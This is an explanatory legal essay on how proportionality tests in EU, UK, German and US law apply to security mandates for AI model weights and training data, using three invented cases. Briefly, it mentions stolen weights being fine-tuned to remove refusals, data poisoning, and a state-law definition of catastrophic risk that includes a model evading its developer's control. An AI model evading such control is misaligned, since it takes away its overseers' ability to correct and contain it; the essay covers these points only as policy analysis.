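# Proportionality Tests for Mandated Security on AI Models and Training Data

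## What is to be secured and what a proportionality test asks

A proportionality test is a method for deciding whether the state has restricted people more than it should in pursuing a public purpose. Courts in Canada and most of Europe apply it to laws that limit basic rights, and European Union institutions must respect the principle behind it when they legislate. The person applying the test asks whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it contributes to that aim at all (suitability), whether a less restrictive measure would serve the aim as well (necessity), and whether the gain outweighs the burden on those it restricts (balancing).

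Governments have begun to impose security duties on developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the same questions apply to those duties. A security mandate is a legal duty to protect a model, its training data or access to either against theft, tampering or unauthorised use. For example, the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Export controls and data protection law partly overlap with such mandates. These rules can burden universities as well as companies, since a university laboratory may lose students, collaborators or the use of a dataset.

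### Weights, training data and access

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without its developer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief who copies the file does not need the training data or the computers used for training, only enough hardware to run the model. The copy lacks the filters and monitoring that the company runs on its own servers, and a modest amount of further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Nobody can recall the copy or switch it off, so a duty to protect weights has to prevent the theft. Theft is not a concern for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, but tampering still is.

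A leak of training data cannot be undone either, but the harm depends on what the data contain. Much of the text behind a large language model comes from public web pages, and stealing a copy mainly hurts the developer's business. Leaked medical records harm the patients, who cannot replace a genome as they would a stolen password. Laboratory measurements can be dangerous even when they contain no personal information, if a reader or a model trained on them could learn how to make a pathogen more harmful. Someone with write access to a dataset can also plant examples that change how the trained model behaves.

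Access means using a model or dataset without possessing it. For example, a researcher might send questions to a model that stays on the developer's machines, or analyse records inside a system that blocks downloads. The operator can keep logs, set limits and close the account. After the account is closed, the user keeps what they have learned, and a user who has collected enough answers can train another model on them (distillation). But the operator can usually limit the damage from letting in the wrong person, which a company cannot do once it has lost control of its weights. This difference supports guarding dangerous weights heavily. It also supports controlled access, under which vetted researchers use a model or dataset on conditions, as a milder alternative to shutting them out.

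### Four questions and a pharmacy

Lawyers usually teach the test through a case about a pharmacy. A Bavarian statute let the authorities license a new pharmacy only if the public needed it for its supply of medicines, and only if it could support itself without undermining neighbouring pharmacies. An applicant wanted to open one in a town of 6,000 people that already had a pharmacy. According to *Entscheidungssammlung Staatsrecht*, a German casebook (Ludwigs, Zentgraf and Axmann, 2022), the authority refused because it thought that one pharmacy was enough, that two could not both earn a living, and that pharmacists might hand out medicines and opiates too freely. The applicant went to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, BVerfG), which held the rule unconstitutional on 11 June 1958.

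In its *Apotheken-decision* (1958), the BVerfG accepted the state's aim, public health, as an interest of the highest rank. But it also observed that limits on entry to an occupation raise the suspicion that they are meant to protect those already in it from competition, an aim that could never justify such limits. A security mandate that only the largest developers can afford invites the same suspicion.

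The suitability test is easy to pass. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, describe it as a check that the means are rationally related to the stated objective, and German judges accept even a slight contribution. Laws do sometimes fail it. Grimm (2007), in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, mentions a hunting law that required falconers to pass a shooting test, although they don't hunt with guns.

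The pharmacy rule failed because the state could neither prove the danger nor show that it needed such a drastic remedy. Other European countries let pharmacists open where they liked without harming public health, and the state had milder tools, such as controls on the manufacture of medicines or a ban on advertising. The judges ranked restrictions on work by severity. Rules about how to practise an occupation are the mildest, requirements for training or other personal qualifications are more severe, and conditions outside the applicant's control, such as the number of pharmacies already in town, are the most severe. A legislator may adopt a more severe kind of rule only after showing, with high probability, that the milder kind cannot deal with the danger.

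Even when a measure works and nothing milder would, a proportionality test still weighs the interests at stake. Stone Sweet and Mathews compare two German decisions of 1929 that show why. In the first, a hunter had shot and wounded a fleeing trespasser. The court in Jena refused to weigh interests, asked only whether the hunter had a gentler way of stopping the man, found none, and declared the shooting lawful. The court in Hamburg, judging a motorist who had driven into another car's path to stop its driver, did ask whether so dangerous an act was proportionate to the interest in catching a wrongdoer. The jurist Rupprecht Krauss argued in 1953 that without balancing, a trivial public interest could justify a severe intrusion. Peter Lerche added in 1961 that officials can make almost any measure look necessary by defining its purpose widely enough. In the same way, sealing every AI laboratory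 becomes necessary if the aim is to prevent every theft of a model.

### From Prussian police law to Canada and Strasbourg

The oldest textual root of the proportionality test is a clause in the Prussian General Law of 1794, which charged the police with taking the "necessary measures" for public peace, security and order. No court held the police to the word "necessary" until the 1880s, when Prussia's Higher Administrative Court, which opened in 1875, began to do so. Stone Sweet and Mathews report two of its rulings from 1886. In one, the police had ordered a landowner to remove a post at the edge of his land as a hazard, and the judges held that the police could only require him to light it after dark. In the other, the police had closed a shop whose owner distributed brandy without a licence, when stopping the brandy would have been enough.

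After 1949 the Federal Constitutional Court carried this reasoning over from police orders to statutes. Grimm, a former judge of the court, writes that its early decisions introduced proportionality as though it needed no justification. The court first explained in detail how the principle works in its pharmacy judgment. It extended the principle to all fundamental freedoms in 1963, and in 1965 traced it to the rule of law and the nature of basic rights.

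The Supreme Court of Canada set out a similar test in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Canadian law presumed that anyone caught with drugs was trafficking in them. The judges accepted that fighting the drug trade was important enough to limit a right, but found it irrational to infer an intent to sell from a very small quantity, so the presumption failed the Canadian counterpart of the suitability test. Grimm considers it an open question whether the Canadian judges borrowed from Germany. In Europe, the principle spread from Germany to most countries with judicial review. The EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights also use it, normally without a separate question about the aim. The U.S. Supreme Court has no general proportionality doctrine, though the strictest form of U.S. constitutional review includes a search for less restrictive means.

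Judges may apply the same proportionality test differently. Grimm reports that laws failing the test usually fail at necessity in Canada and at balancing in Germany. Part of the reason is that when a law costs someone money, a milder measure always exists, because the state could pay instead. German judges therefore treat necessity as uninformative in such cases and decide them by balancing. This matters for security mandates because their burden is often financial.

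### Tiers set in advance

Proportionality differs from risk-based regulation, although both tie the weight of a rule to the size of a danger. Under risk-based regulation, the regulator sorts activities into tiers beforehand and attaches duties to each tier. The AI Act has four tiers: unacceptable (which it bans), high, limited and minimal risk. It adds separate duties for general-purpose models. A proportionality test has no tiers, and the reviewer asks the four questions about one burden on one group of people.

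The EU presents the AI Act's tiers as a way of being proportionate. Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Act is tiered but not truly risk-based. Ebers is a law professor at the University of Tartu and wrote the paper with support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, which is a reason to assess each of its points separately.

One objection to the AI Act is that it considers harms but not benefits. The EU's rules on medical devices let a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefit outweighs it, and Ebers finds that the AI Act does not allow this as clearly. This is the strongest of the objections, because a proportionality test has to weigh harms against benefits. Another objection is about evidence, since the Commission relied heavily on public consultations, and neither the Act nor its accompanying documents explain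 how the drafters chose the high-risk uses. The list also classifies uses by sector and purpose, so it can cover a tool for finding duplicates in a dataset, and the provider then has to document why the tool is harmless.

Ebers also criticizes the Act's compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ebers objects that risk also depends on design, training quality and use, that models below the threshold can be as risky as models above it, and that France and Germany lobbied to keep two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. These objections show that the threshold is crude but not that it is useless, because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do, and the Act treats the number as a presumption. Ebers also complains that regulators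 cannot quantify systemic risks as they can other risks. Applied strictly, that objection would rule out precautions against any catastrophe that has not yet happened.

A tier's threshold identifies which developers owe a duty, but a regulator cannot settle whether that duty is excessive for a particular developer just by citing the tier.

### Who applies the test, and when

The duty of proportionality falls first on the legislator. A protocol to the EU treaties requires those who draft EU laws to minimise the burdens on businesses and citizens, among others, and to keep them commensurate with the objective. The 1958 judgment also addressed its limits primarily to the legislator, with the court checking that they were observed. However, legislators must write rules for models that do not exist yet.

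An agency then turns the statute into a standard, for instance by naming the kind of attacker a developer must be able to stop, which is the idea behind security levels. The agency usually has better technical knowledge than the legislature but less freedom, since it cannot go beyond the statute. Where the law requires "appropriate" cybersecurity, the company's staff must then decide whether that means a locked server room or a separate building with armed guards. They know the model best, but they also have an interest in choosing the cheaper option.

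Courts apply the test last, usually after someone has complained, and how closely they examine the earlier answers varies between legal systems. Stone Sweet and Mathews point out that judges may go through the questions twice, once for the statute and once for the decision an official took under it. An order against a particular laboratory can therefore be unlawful even if the statute is sound.

### Three invented cases

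Three invented cases make the later steps of the test concrete.

Case A is a company's closed model, trained with 3×10^26 operations, thirty times the AI Act's threshold. It gives novices material help towards building a biological weapon. No open-weight model equals it, so a thief would gain something they could not download. The burden of protecting the weights falls mainly on the company, but also on outside researchers who want to study the model.

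Case B concerns a university consortium's model. It took 2×10^24 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold, and is weaker than several open-weight models, so a thief could get a better model by downloading one of those. The team includes 40 foreign doctoral students. A rule that kept foreign nationals away from the weights would resemble the Bavarian pharmacy law in that the students could do nothing to satisfy it.

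Case C is a research dataset with no model, so a compute threshold cannot apply to it. It holds the genomes of 5,000 patients and measurements of how mutations in a virus change its transmissibility. Security is needed both to protect the patients' privacy and to keep anyone from using the virus measurements to cause an outbreak. Deleting the patients' names would protect their privacy only partly, because a genome can identify a person without a name, and it would not reduce the risk of an outbreak. Deleting the virus measurements would remove data that many legitimate users want.

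## Finding which legal test applies and how strict it is

The intensity of review is how closely a court examines the regulator's own answers to the four questions. It depends on the right at stake and on who imposed the duty, so the text of a security mandate alone does not settle how hard it will be to defend. Suppose a government orders a company to keep its model weights on machines with no internet connection. If the company complains about the cost, judges in most legal systems will let the order stand unless it is plainly unreasonable. They may want evidence on every point if a scientist complains that the order ended a research project, or if the order names one company and spares equally risky competitors. Who imposed the duty matters because an EU regulation, a British minister's order and an act of the US Congress come under different constitutional rules.

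### Two proportionality rules in EU law

A security mandate from the EU may have to satisfy two proportionality rules. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union bars the EU from going further than the treaties' objectives require, in either the content or the form of its action. It applies to every EU measure, even one that limits nobody's rights. Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights applies only where a measure limits a Charter right. The limit must be set out in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary for an aim of general interest or to protect other people's rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland v The Minister for Communications, Marine and Natural Resources* (2013), the published keywords of an adviser's opinion to the Court of Justice list the two rules as separate questions.

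The Charter binds national governments only when they implement EU law. A government that imposes a security duty on its own laboratories on its own initiative is therefore bound mainly by its national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

One security duty can affect several Charter rights. A developer that must pay for guards and hardened servers can invoke the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16, which gives fairly weak protection because the Charter recognises it only "in accordance with" EU and national law. A laboratory barred from publishing its weights can invoke freedom of expression under Article 11 and freedom of research under Article 13. The Court of Justice has rarely decided cases on Article 13, but in 2020 it held that Hungary had breached academic freedom by letting foreign universities operate only if their home country signed a treaty with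 Hungary. Like the Bavarian pharmacy applicant, a university could do little to meet that condition itself.

The right to data protection in Article 8 can support a security mandate or weigh against it. Patients can invoke it to demand better security for their records, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turns that right into detailed duties. But security measures also collect data about people, so a mandate limits the rights of employees and outside researchers if it makes a developer check the employees' finances or log every question the researchers put to a model.

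### Hormones and telephone records

The lenient standard comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte Fedesa* (1990). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had banned certain hormones in livestock farming in 1988. A European animal health federation and several companies objected that the ban was unworkable and would create a black market (suitability), that information and advice would reassure consumers just as well (necessity), and that traders would lose a great deal of money (balancing).

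The judges recited the full test, including the duty to choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures, then explained why they would not apply it strictly. The treaty gave the legislature political responsibility for agriculture, so a court could annul a measure in that field only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. The judges refused even to order an inquiry into whether the five disputed hormones were safe, since national authorities disagreed about the danger and the Council was entitled to respond with a ban. The Council was also entitled to think that labels would not remove the barriers to trade. The judges thought the objectives important enough to justify the traders' losses.

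Under this standard, disagreement among experts helps the regulator. The Court later applied the standard outside agriculture, including to laws that harmonise product rules across the EU. The power to pass such laws is also the main legal basis of the AI Act. A developer that challenged the Act's cybersecurity duty on cost alone would probably lose.

The Court of Justice applied a much stricter standard in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). A 2006 directive had required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years, so that the police could use them against serious crime. The judges named four factors that can reduce the legislature's discretion: the field concerned, the nature of the right, the seriousness of the interference and its purpose. They found the interference with privacy wide and particularly serious, so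 they reviewed the directive strictly.

Even under strict review, the directive passed the tests of legitimate aim and suitability. The judges accepted the fight against serious crime as a proper aim, and they found retention suitable even though criminals could switch to anonymous means of communication. The directive failed at necessity. It covered practically the entire European population, including people with no link to crime and people whose communications were subject to professional secrecy. It did not limit how many officials could see the records, require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand, or tie the length of storage to the usefulness of the data. The judges added that even an aim as important as fighting terrorism does not by itself make a measure necessary.

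They also found the directive's security rules too weak for such a large and sensitive collection of data. A developer's complaint about the cost of security would not reveal that kind of flaw.

The judgment is most useful for drafting security mandates that require surveillance of people. A rule that makes a developer vet its staff should specify which staff, what the developer may ask, who sees the answers and when the developer must delete them. Citing national security will not make up for leaving out these limits. The regulator has much more freedom where the mandate costs only money.

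### One Iranian bank

British courts apply proportionality when a measure limits a right under the European Convention or when a statute requires it, as the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 does. The Act let the Treasury order British financial firms to stop dealing with a foreign bank, but the order had to be proportionate to the risk to the national interest from a threat such as nuclear proliferation. On 9 October 2009 the Treasury cut Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, off from the whole British financial sector because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2013), the bank had served two entities linked to the weapons programme without knowing of the link.

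The bank lost in two courts before winning in the UK Supreme Court in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), by five votes to four on the substance of the order and six to three on the procedure. Lord Sumption, who wrote the leading judgment, applied the usual four questions. Lord Reed, who dissented, framed the necessity question a little more generously to the government, counting an alternative only if it would not unacceptably compromise the objective. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) traces Lord Reed's version to the Canadian *Oakes* case.

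No judge doubted that the aim was important. The majority accepted that the danger of nuclear proliferation justified precaution, and that judging whether a measure would reduce it was mainly a task for ministers, partly because some of the information was secret. The order still failed, for two reasons. First, the Treasury did not explain why it had picked Bank Mellat, when the risk that a customer might use ordinary banking services to buy parts for a weapons programme is inherent in banking and comparable banks posed the same risk. Second, the Treasury defended the order in court with a justification that ministers had not given Parliament and that was partly inconsistent with what they had said there. The majority held that singling out the bank was arbitrary, and that the harm to it was out of proportion to anything the order could be expected to achieve.

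The dissenting judges thought the majority had left the Treasury too little discretion, and they saw good reasons for not involving every Iranian bank. Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* reports that Lord Reed pointed to a witness statement. In it, the witness acknowledged that weapons-linked customers could in principle move to other Iranian banks, but argued that the order might lead British banks to wind down their business with Iran generally. This is a fair reply on suitability, since a measure against one bank can deter dealings with the rest, but it is weaker on fairness, because any of the other banks would have served equally well as the example.

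The bank also won because it had received no advance notice. The order took effect immediately and could stand for up to 28 days before Parliament approved it. The majority held that someone whom an order specifically targets should have a chance to respond beforehand, unless the statute excludes this or it would be impractical or defeat the order's purpose. Notice would not have defeated the purpose of this order, because the bank could rearrange its affairs as easily after the order as before it. The Treasury could also have shown the bank earlier the material that it later had to disclose in court. A right to sue afterwards was inadequate because the damage began at once. The minority objected that Parliament had laid down a detailed procedure that did not require advance notice, and that judges should not rewrite it.

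The order harmed the bank both in Britain and abroad. In the High Court judgment, published by The National Archives, the Treasury's lawyer argued that the bank could find replacement business in other markets. The bank replied that its reputation had suffered and that firms to which the order did not apply had withdrawn vital services abroad. The judge found the effect significant. A regulator that names one AI developer as a security risk should expect something similar, as cloud providers and customers may leave even if no order requires them to.

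The exception for cases where notice would defeat the order matters for model weights. A developer that learns of a planned ban on releasing its weights could publish them the same evening, and nobody could undo that. A regulator would therefore have a good reason to impose a release ban first and hear the developer immediately afterwards. It would usually not have that reason when requiring a security upgrade, because a developer could do little to defeat the order if it were told in advance to improve its security within six months.

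### Tiers of scrutiny in the United States

American courts have no general proportionality test. Instead, they assign each challenge to a tier of scrutiny, which largely determines the rest of the analysis. A federal security duty that affects only money and business methods normally gets rational basis review, which the government passes if the law has any conceivable legitimate purpose. A law that restricts speech because of its content gets strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws that burden speech without targeting its content get intermediate scrutiny, which falls between the two. A developer's main way to obtain closer review is therefore a free speech claim under the First Amendment, although regulations must also satisfy administrative law, and US export statutes contain some limits of their own.

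The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the closest precedent for a security measure that burdens speech. TikTok had 170 million users in the United States, and Chinese law required its parent company, ByteDance, to cooperate with Chinese intelligence. Congress made it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. TikTok and a group of users sued, and the court upheld the law on 17 January, a week after the hearing.

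In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, because a law that regulated only corporate control would still take away a place where users speak. This is a useful precedent for outside researchers, who may lose access to a model because of a duty that falls only on its developer. The Court then chose intermediate scrutiny because the government's aim was to keep China from collecting Americans' personal data, which had nothing to do with what people said on the platform, and because TikTok could not have escaped the law by changing its content.

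To pass intermediate scrutiny, a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because the country had better ways of getting information. The judges answered that Congress may act on reasonable inferences from substantial evidence and does not have to wait for the harm to happen.

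The standard for considering alternatives is noticeably less strict than the European necessity test. The challengers proposed disclosure requirements, limits on data sharing, a draft security agreement that ByteDance had negotiated with the government, and the law's own general procedure for designating risky apps. The court did not ask whether each of these would have worked equally well. A law that burdens speech without targeting its content is not invalid just because a judge finds that a milder measure would have been adequate, as long as the law is not substantially broader than necessary. The government must still consider alternatives. The court contrasted the case with a Massachusetts law it struck down in 2014, where the state had not considered milder measures that other jurisdictions had used successfully.

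Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning, did consider some alternatives. He reasoned that warning users would not protect the people in their contact lists, that American criminal penalties would not deter Chinese agents, and that the software might be too large and complex for anyone to detect a violation. It also mattered to him that the government had negotiated for years before turning to such a dramatic remedy. Regulators of a fast-moving technology will rarely have such a long record of negotiation.

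The Supreme Court called its holding in *TikTok* narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry, so the case does not give general permission for security mandates. Control by a foreign adversary justified the special treatment of TikTok, while most frontier developers in the United States are American companies. The Court also relied only on the public record and left aside the classified evidence that the government had filed. A regulator whose best evidence of attempted model theft is secret should not assume that a court will consider it. But the appeals court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law, so a security measure can survive even the strictest test.

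### Are model weights speech?

If weights are speech, a restriction on sharing them meets at least intermediate scrutiny. The argument for the strictest review needs four premises:

1. Technical writing that conveys ideas is speech, even if a computer can also run it.
2. Model weights convey ideas in the same way, or publishing them does.
3. The security rule restricts somebody's ability to publish or receive them.
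4. The rule does so because of what the weights express, and not because of what they do.

Two disputes over encryption support the claim about technical writing. In the 1990s, US export rules required a licence for publishing encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that source code is expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. *Bernstein* is famous but not binding, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules.

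*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website. The federal appeals court covering Ohio held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that intermediate scrutiny applies because code can do things, such as encrypt a message. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

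The dispute about AI is mostly over whether model weights resemble source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they do not, because people write source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function primarily as instructions for machines. *Junger* relied on programmers being able to read source code, but nobody can read a trillion numbers. Researchers learn from analysing weights, but biologists also learn from analysing viruses, and that does not make a virus sample speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on litigation risks, also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

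Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has also published the opposite view, that a language model is a model of expressive activity and has a claim to be "pure speech" itself, protected by strict scrutiny, though the article describes this point as contestable. The difficulty with this view is identifying a speaker. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT choosing Paul as the best Beatle, which is hard to describe as one person's message to another because everyone at OpenAI might reject that opinion. The same article accepts that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

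Listeners' rights offer a way around this difficulty. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, relies partly on a right to information, and the *TikTok* judges confirmed that freedom of speech includes the right to receive what others distribute. A researcher who wants to download a model may therefore have a claim even if the model is nobody's speech. This argument seems more promising, but no court is likely to extend it to every useful file.

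A duty to protect weights against theft does not restrict publication if the company intended to keep them secret anyway, and thieves have no First Amendment right to its files. A ban on releasing weights, or a requirement to obtain a licence before release, restricts publication directly, and judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints. Much of the constitutional debate therefore concerns open-weight models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

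It can be hard to tell whether a security rule regulates content. A compute threshold does not depend on content, but a rule that applies once a model can explain how to make a pathogen more harmful refers to what the model would say, and a developer could call that a restriction on a topic. The government would answer that it is regulating an ability, as the export rules in *Junger* regulated the ability to encrypt. That answer seems stronger for tests that measure whether a novice succeeds at a dangerous task than for tests that check whether the model discusses it. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also examines whether weights count as protected expression, and lists "functional vs. expressive" among its themes.

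It is unclear whether model weights are speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes that any licensing regime for them include First Amendment protections anyway. American law has a model for this in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Supreme Court required the licensing board to decide quickly and to bear the burden of going to court to stop a film, and required a judge to then rule promptly. These protections would slow a regulator somewhat, but a regime without them could be struck down entirely if a court later decided that weights are speech. They would also help developers if weights turn out not to be speech.

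The current US arrangement would be hard to defend on these terms. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system for AI models and notes that the government had not published the framework, leaving it unclear which models it covers. Without knowing the standard, nobody can check whether officials are applying it consistently.

### The tests applied to Cases A and B

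The table sets out the tests by jurisdiction and by the kind of burden.

| Jurisdiction and burden | Test | Who must prove what | Room left to the regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, mainly economic burden | Suitable, least onerous, not excessive; annulled only if manifestly inappropriate | The challenger must show a manifest error | Wide |
| EU, serious limit on a Charter right | Article 52(1), with strict necessity | The legislature must show clear limits and safeguards | Narrow |
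| UK, order against a named company | Four questions, plus fair notice | The government must justify the order and the choice of target | Wide on security forecasts, narrow on unexplained differences |
| US, no burden on speech | Rational basis | The challenger must rule out every legitimate reason | Very wide |
| US, burden on speech unrelated to content | Intermediate scrutiny | The government must have substantial evidence and must not go substantially too far | Fairly wide |
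| US, restriction based on content | Strict scrutiny | The government must prove a compelling interest and narrow tailoring | Narrow |

If the EU requires strong protection for the weights in Case A, the closed model that could help novices build a biological weapon, the company can invoke its freedom to conduct a business, but it would have to show that the duty is manifestly inappropriate, and on these facts it can't. Outside researchers have a better case if the duty shuts them out completely, because they can rely on freedom of research and a court may ask why supervised access would not be enough. In the United States, a duty to guard weights that the company already keeps secret would probably meet only rational basis review. A ban on release would raise the speech question, though the government could defend it even under strict scrutiny if its evidence of the biological danger is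 public and strong.

The regulator in Case A could most easily make a mistake in the UK. If a minister ordered only this company to move its weights offline, while a competitor's model gave novices the same help, the order would repeat the error in *Bank Mellat*, however real the danger. The minister would have to explain the difference in treatment, for example by showing that the competitor's weights are already offline, and should let the company respond before the order takes effect.

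In Case B, by contrast, a rule that kept the university consortium's 40 foreign doctoral students away from the weights of its weaker model would seriously limit freedom of research under EU law, and the regulator would struggle to name a benefit that outweighs it. The rule might fail even the lenient standard, since a thief has no reason to steal this model. A British court would ask why foreign students are a greater risk than their British colleagues. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, asked the same question about the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects. It declared the detention power incompatible with human rights law, partly because the power did not cover British suspects who posed a similar threat.

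The rule is most likely to survive in the United States, where its chances depend partly on which government adopts it. The Supreme Court gives Congress and the president wide latitude over foreign nationals. It usually applies strict scrutiny when a state disadvantages them, although appeals courts disagree about whether this protects people on temporary visas, which most foreign students hold. A federal rule that kept the 40 students from working on the weights could therefore stand even though it would achieve almost nothing. If the same rule also stopped the consortium from publishing its weights, and a court treated publication as speech, the government would need substantial evidence that the ban reduces some danger, which it would struggle to find because better models are free to download.

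## Stating the harm and measuring how much a model could add to it

A regulator has to name the asset, who might steal it, how they might misuse it and what harm would follow before anyone can apply these tests to a security mandate. "Security" alone is too vague an aim because, as Lerche argued in 1961, a wide enough purpose makes almost any measure look necessary.

Suppose a minister orders the company in Case A, whose closed model gives novices material help towards a biological weapon, to "keep the model secure". The minister might want to protect the company's lead over its competitors, the country's lead over a rival state, or the public from an epidemic, and each aim would justify different measures. A version that a court could test might read:

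*To reduce the chance that a criminal or terrorist group without state backing copies the model's weights, removes its refusals and uses it to make a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.*

Each part of this sentence limits what the regulator can require. The aim is to protect the weights, so it cannot justify securing the company's research papers. The thief has no state backing, so the aim cannot justify defences that matter only against a foreign intelligence service. The misuse depends on people who could not make the weapon alone, so the regulator needs evidence that the model helps such people.

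A regulator who also worries about states should write a second aim. A state weapons programme can hire microbiologists, so a finding that the model helps novices is little evidence of what the programme would gain. The regulator could reasonably argue that novices would get the weights if state hackers leaked or sold them, but this would need separate evidence about what states do with stolen files.

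Narrow aims can miss dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The remedy is to add aims as evidence appears, since a catch-all aim would again justify every measure. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, already asks developers to set a "Security Goal" that lists the kinds of attacker they mean to stop. Developers may follow the code to show compliance with the AI Act.

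### Catastrophic risk in three state laws

Three US states have put numbers on the harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of these things:

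- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. It also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model).

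The definition includes storage, so it can cover a model that sits unused on a server, which is the situation a duty to protect weights deals with. But if a criminal steals the weights and personally directs a cyberattack, the attack seems to fall outside the definition because a human is overseeing the model. Thousands of small frauds that never add up to one incident also seem to fall outside it.

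The bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed to amend that state's RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as the California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). California, New York and Illinois all require a developer to publish a transparency report before it "deploys" a new frontier model. Illinois does not count giving someone the model mainly for research, development or evaluation as deployment, while the California and New York exemptions mention only development and evaluation. A Californian developer that lends a model to a university for research may therefore have to argue that the research is a form of evaluation.

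All three laws also require a developer to report a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied Case A's weights and nobody had yet come to harm, the company would not have to report the theft under these definitions. Regulators could then lack a record of how often thieves succeed, which is the best evidence for a security mandate.

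### Counting operations

The laws also set thresholds, because a definition of harm does not identify which developers owe a duty. *Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of the AI Act's rule on systemic risk, sets the threshold for presuming such risk at 10^25 training operations. The three states use 10^26 and count any later fine-tuning by the developer. They reserve their heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, for developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

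| | Operations | Heavier duties | In force | Ways to correct the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | More than 10^25 | All models with systemic risk | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Developers can contest the presumption; the Commission can designate other models and must update the number when necessary |
| California | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Yearly recommendations to the legislature, due from 2027 |
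| New York | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 | Yearly report that may recommend changes, from 2028 |
| Illinois | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Yearly report that may recommend changes, from 2029 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the thresholds in the three states as materially identical. New York's legislature first used the cost of computing to decide which developers to cover, then agreed to switch to revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

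Case A, at 3×10^26 operations, crosses both compute thresholds, and Case B crosses neither. In the three states, though, whether the company in Case A must publish a framework depends on its revenue. A revenue test keeps costs in line with what a firm can pay, which counts in its favour when a court weighs the burden. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up with $100 million in revenue may hold weights as dangerous as a larger firm's and guard them less well.

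Compute can also overstate a model's danger. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on US export policy, puts the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8×10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. Anyone can download that model, so a thief would gain nothing from stealing the weights of an equally capable one, yet a company that trained one today would face the EU presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months.

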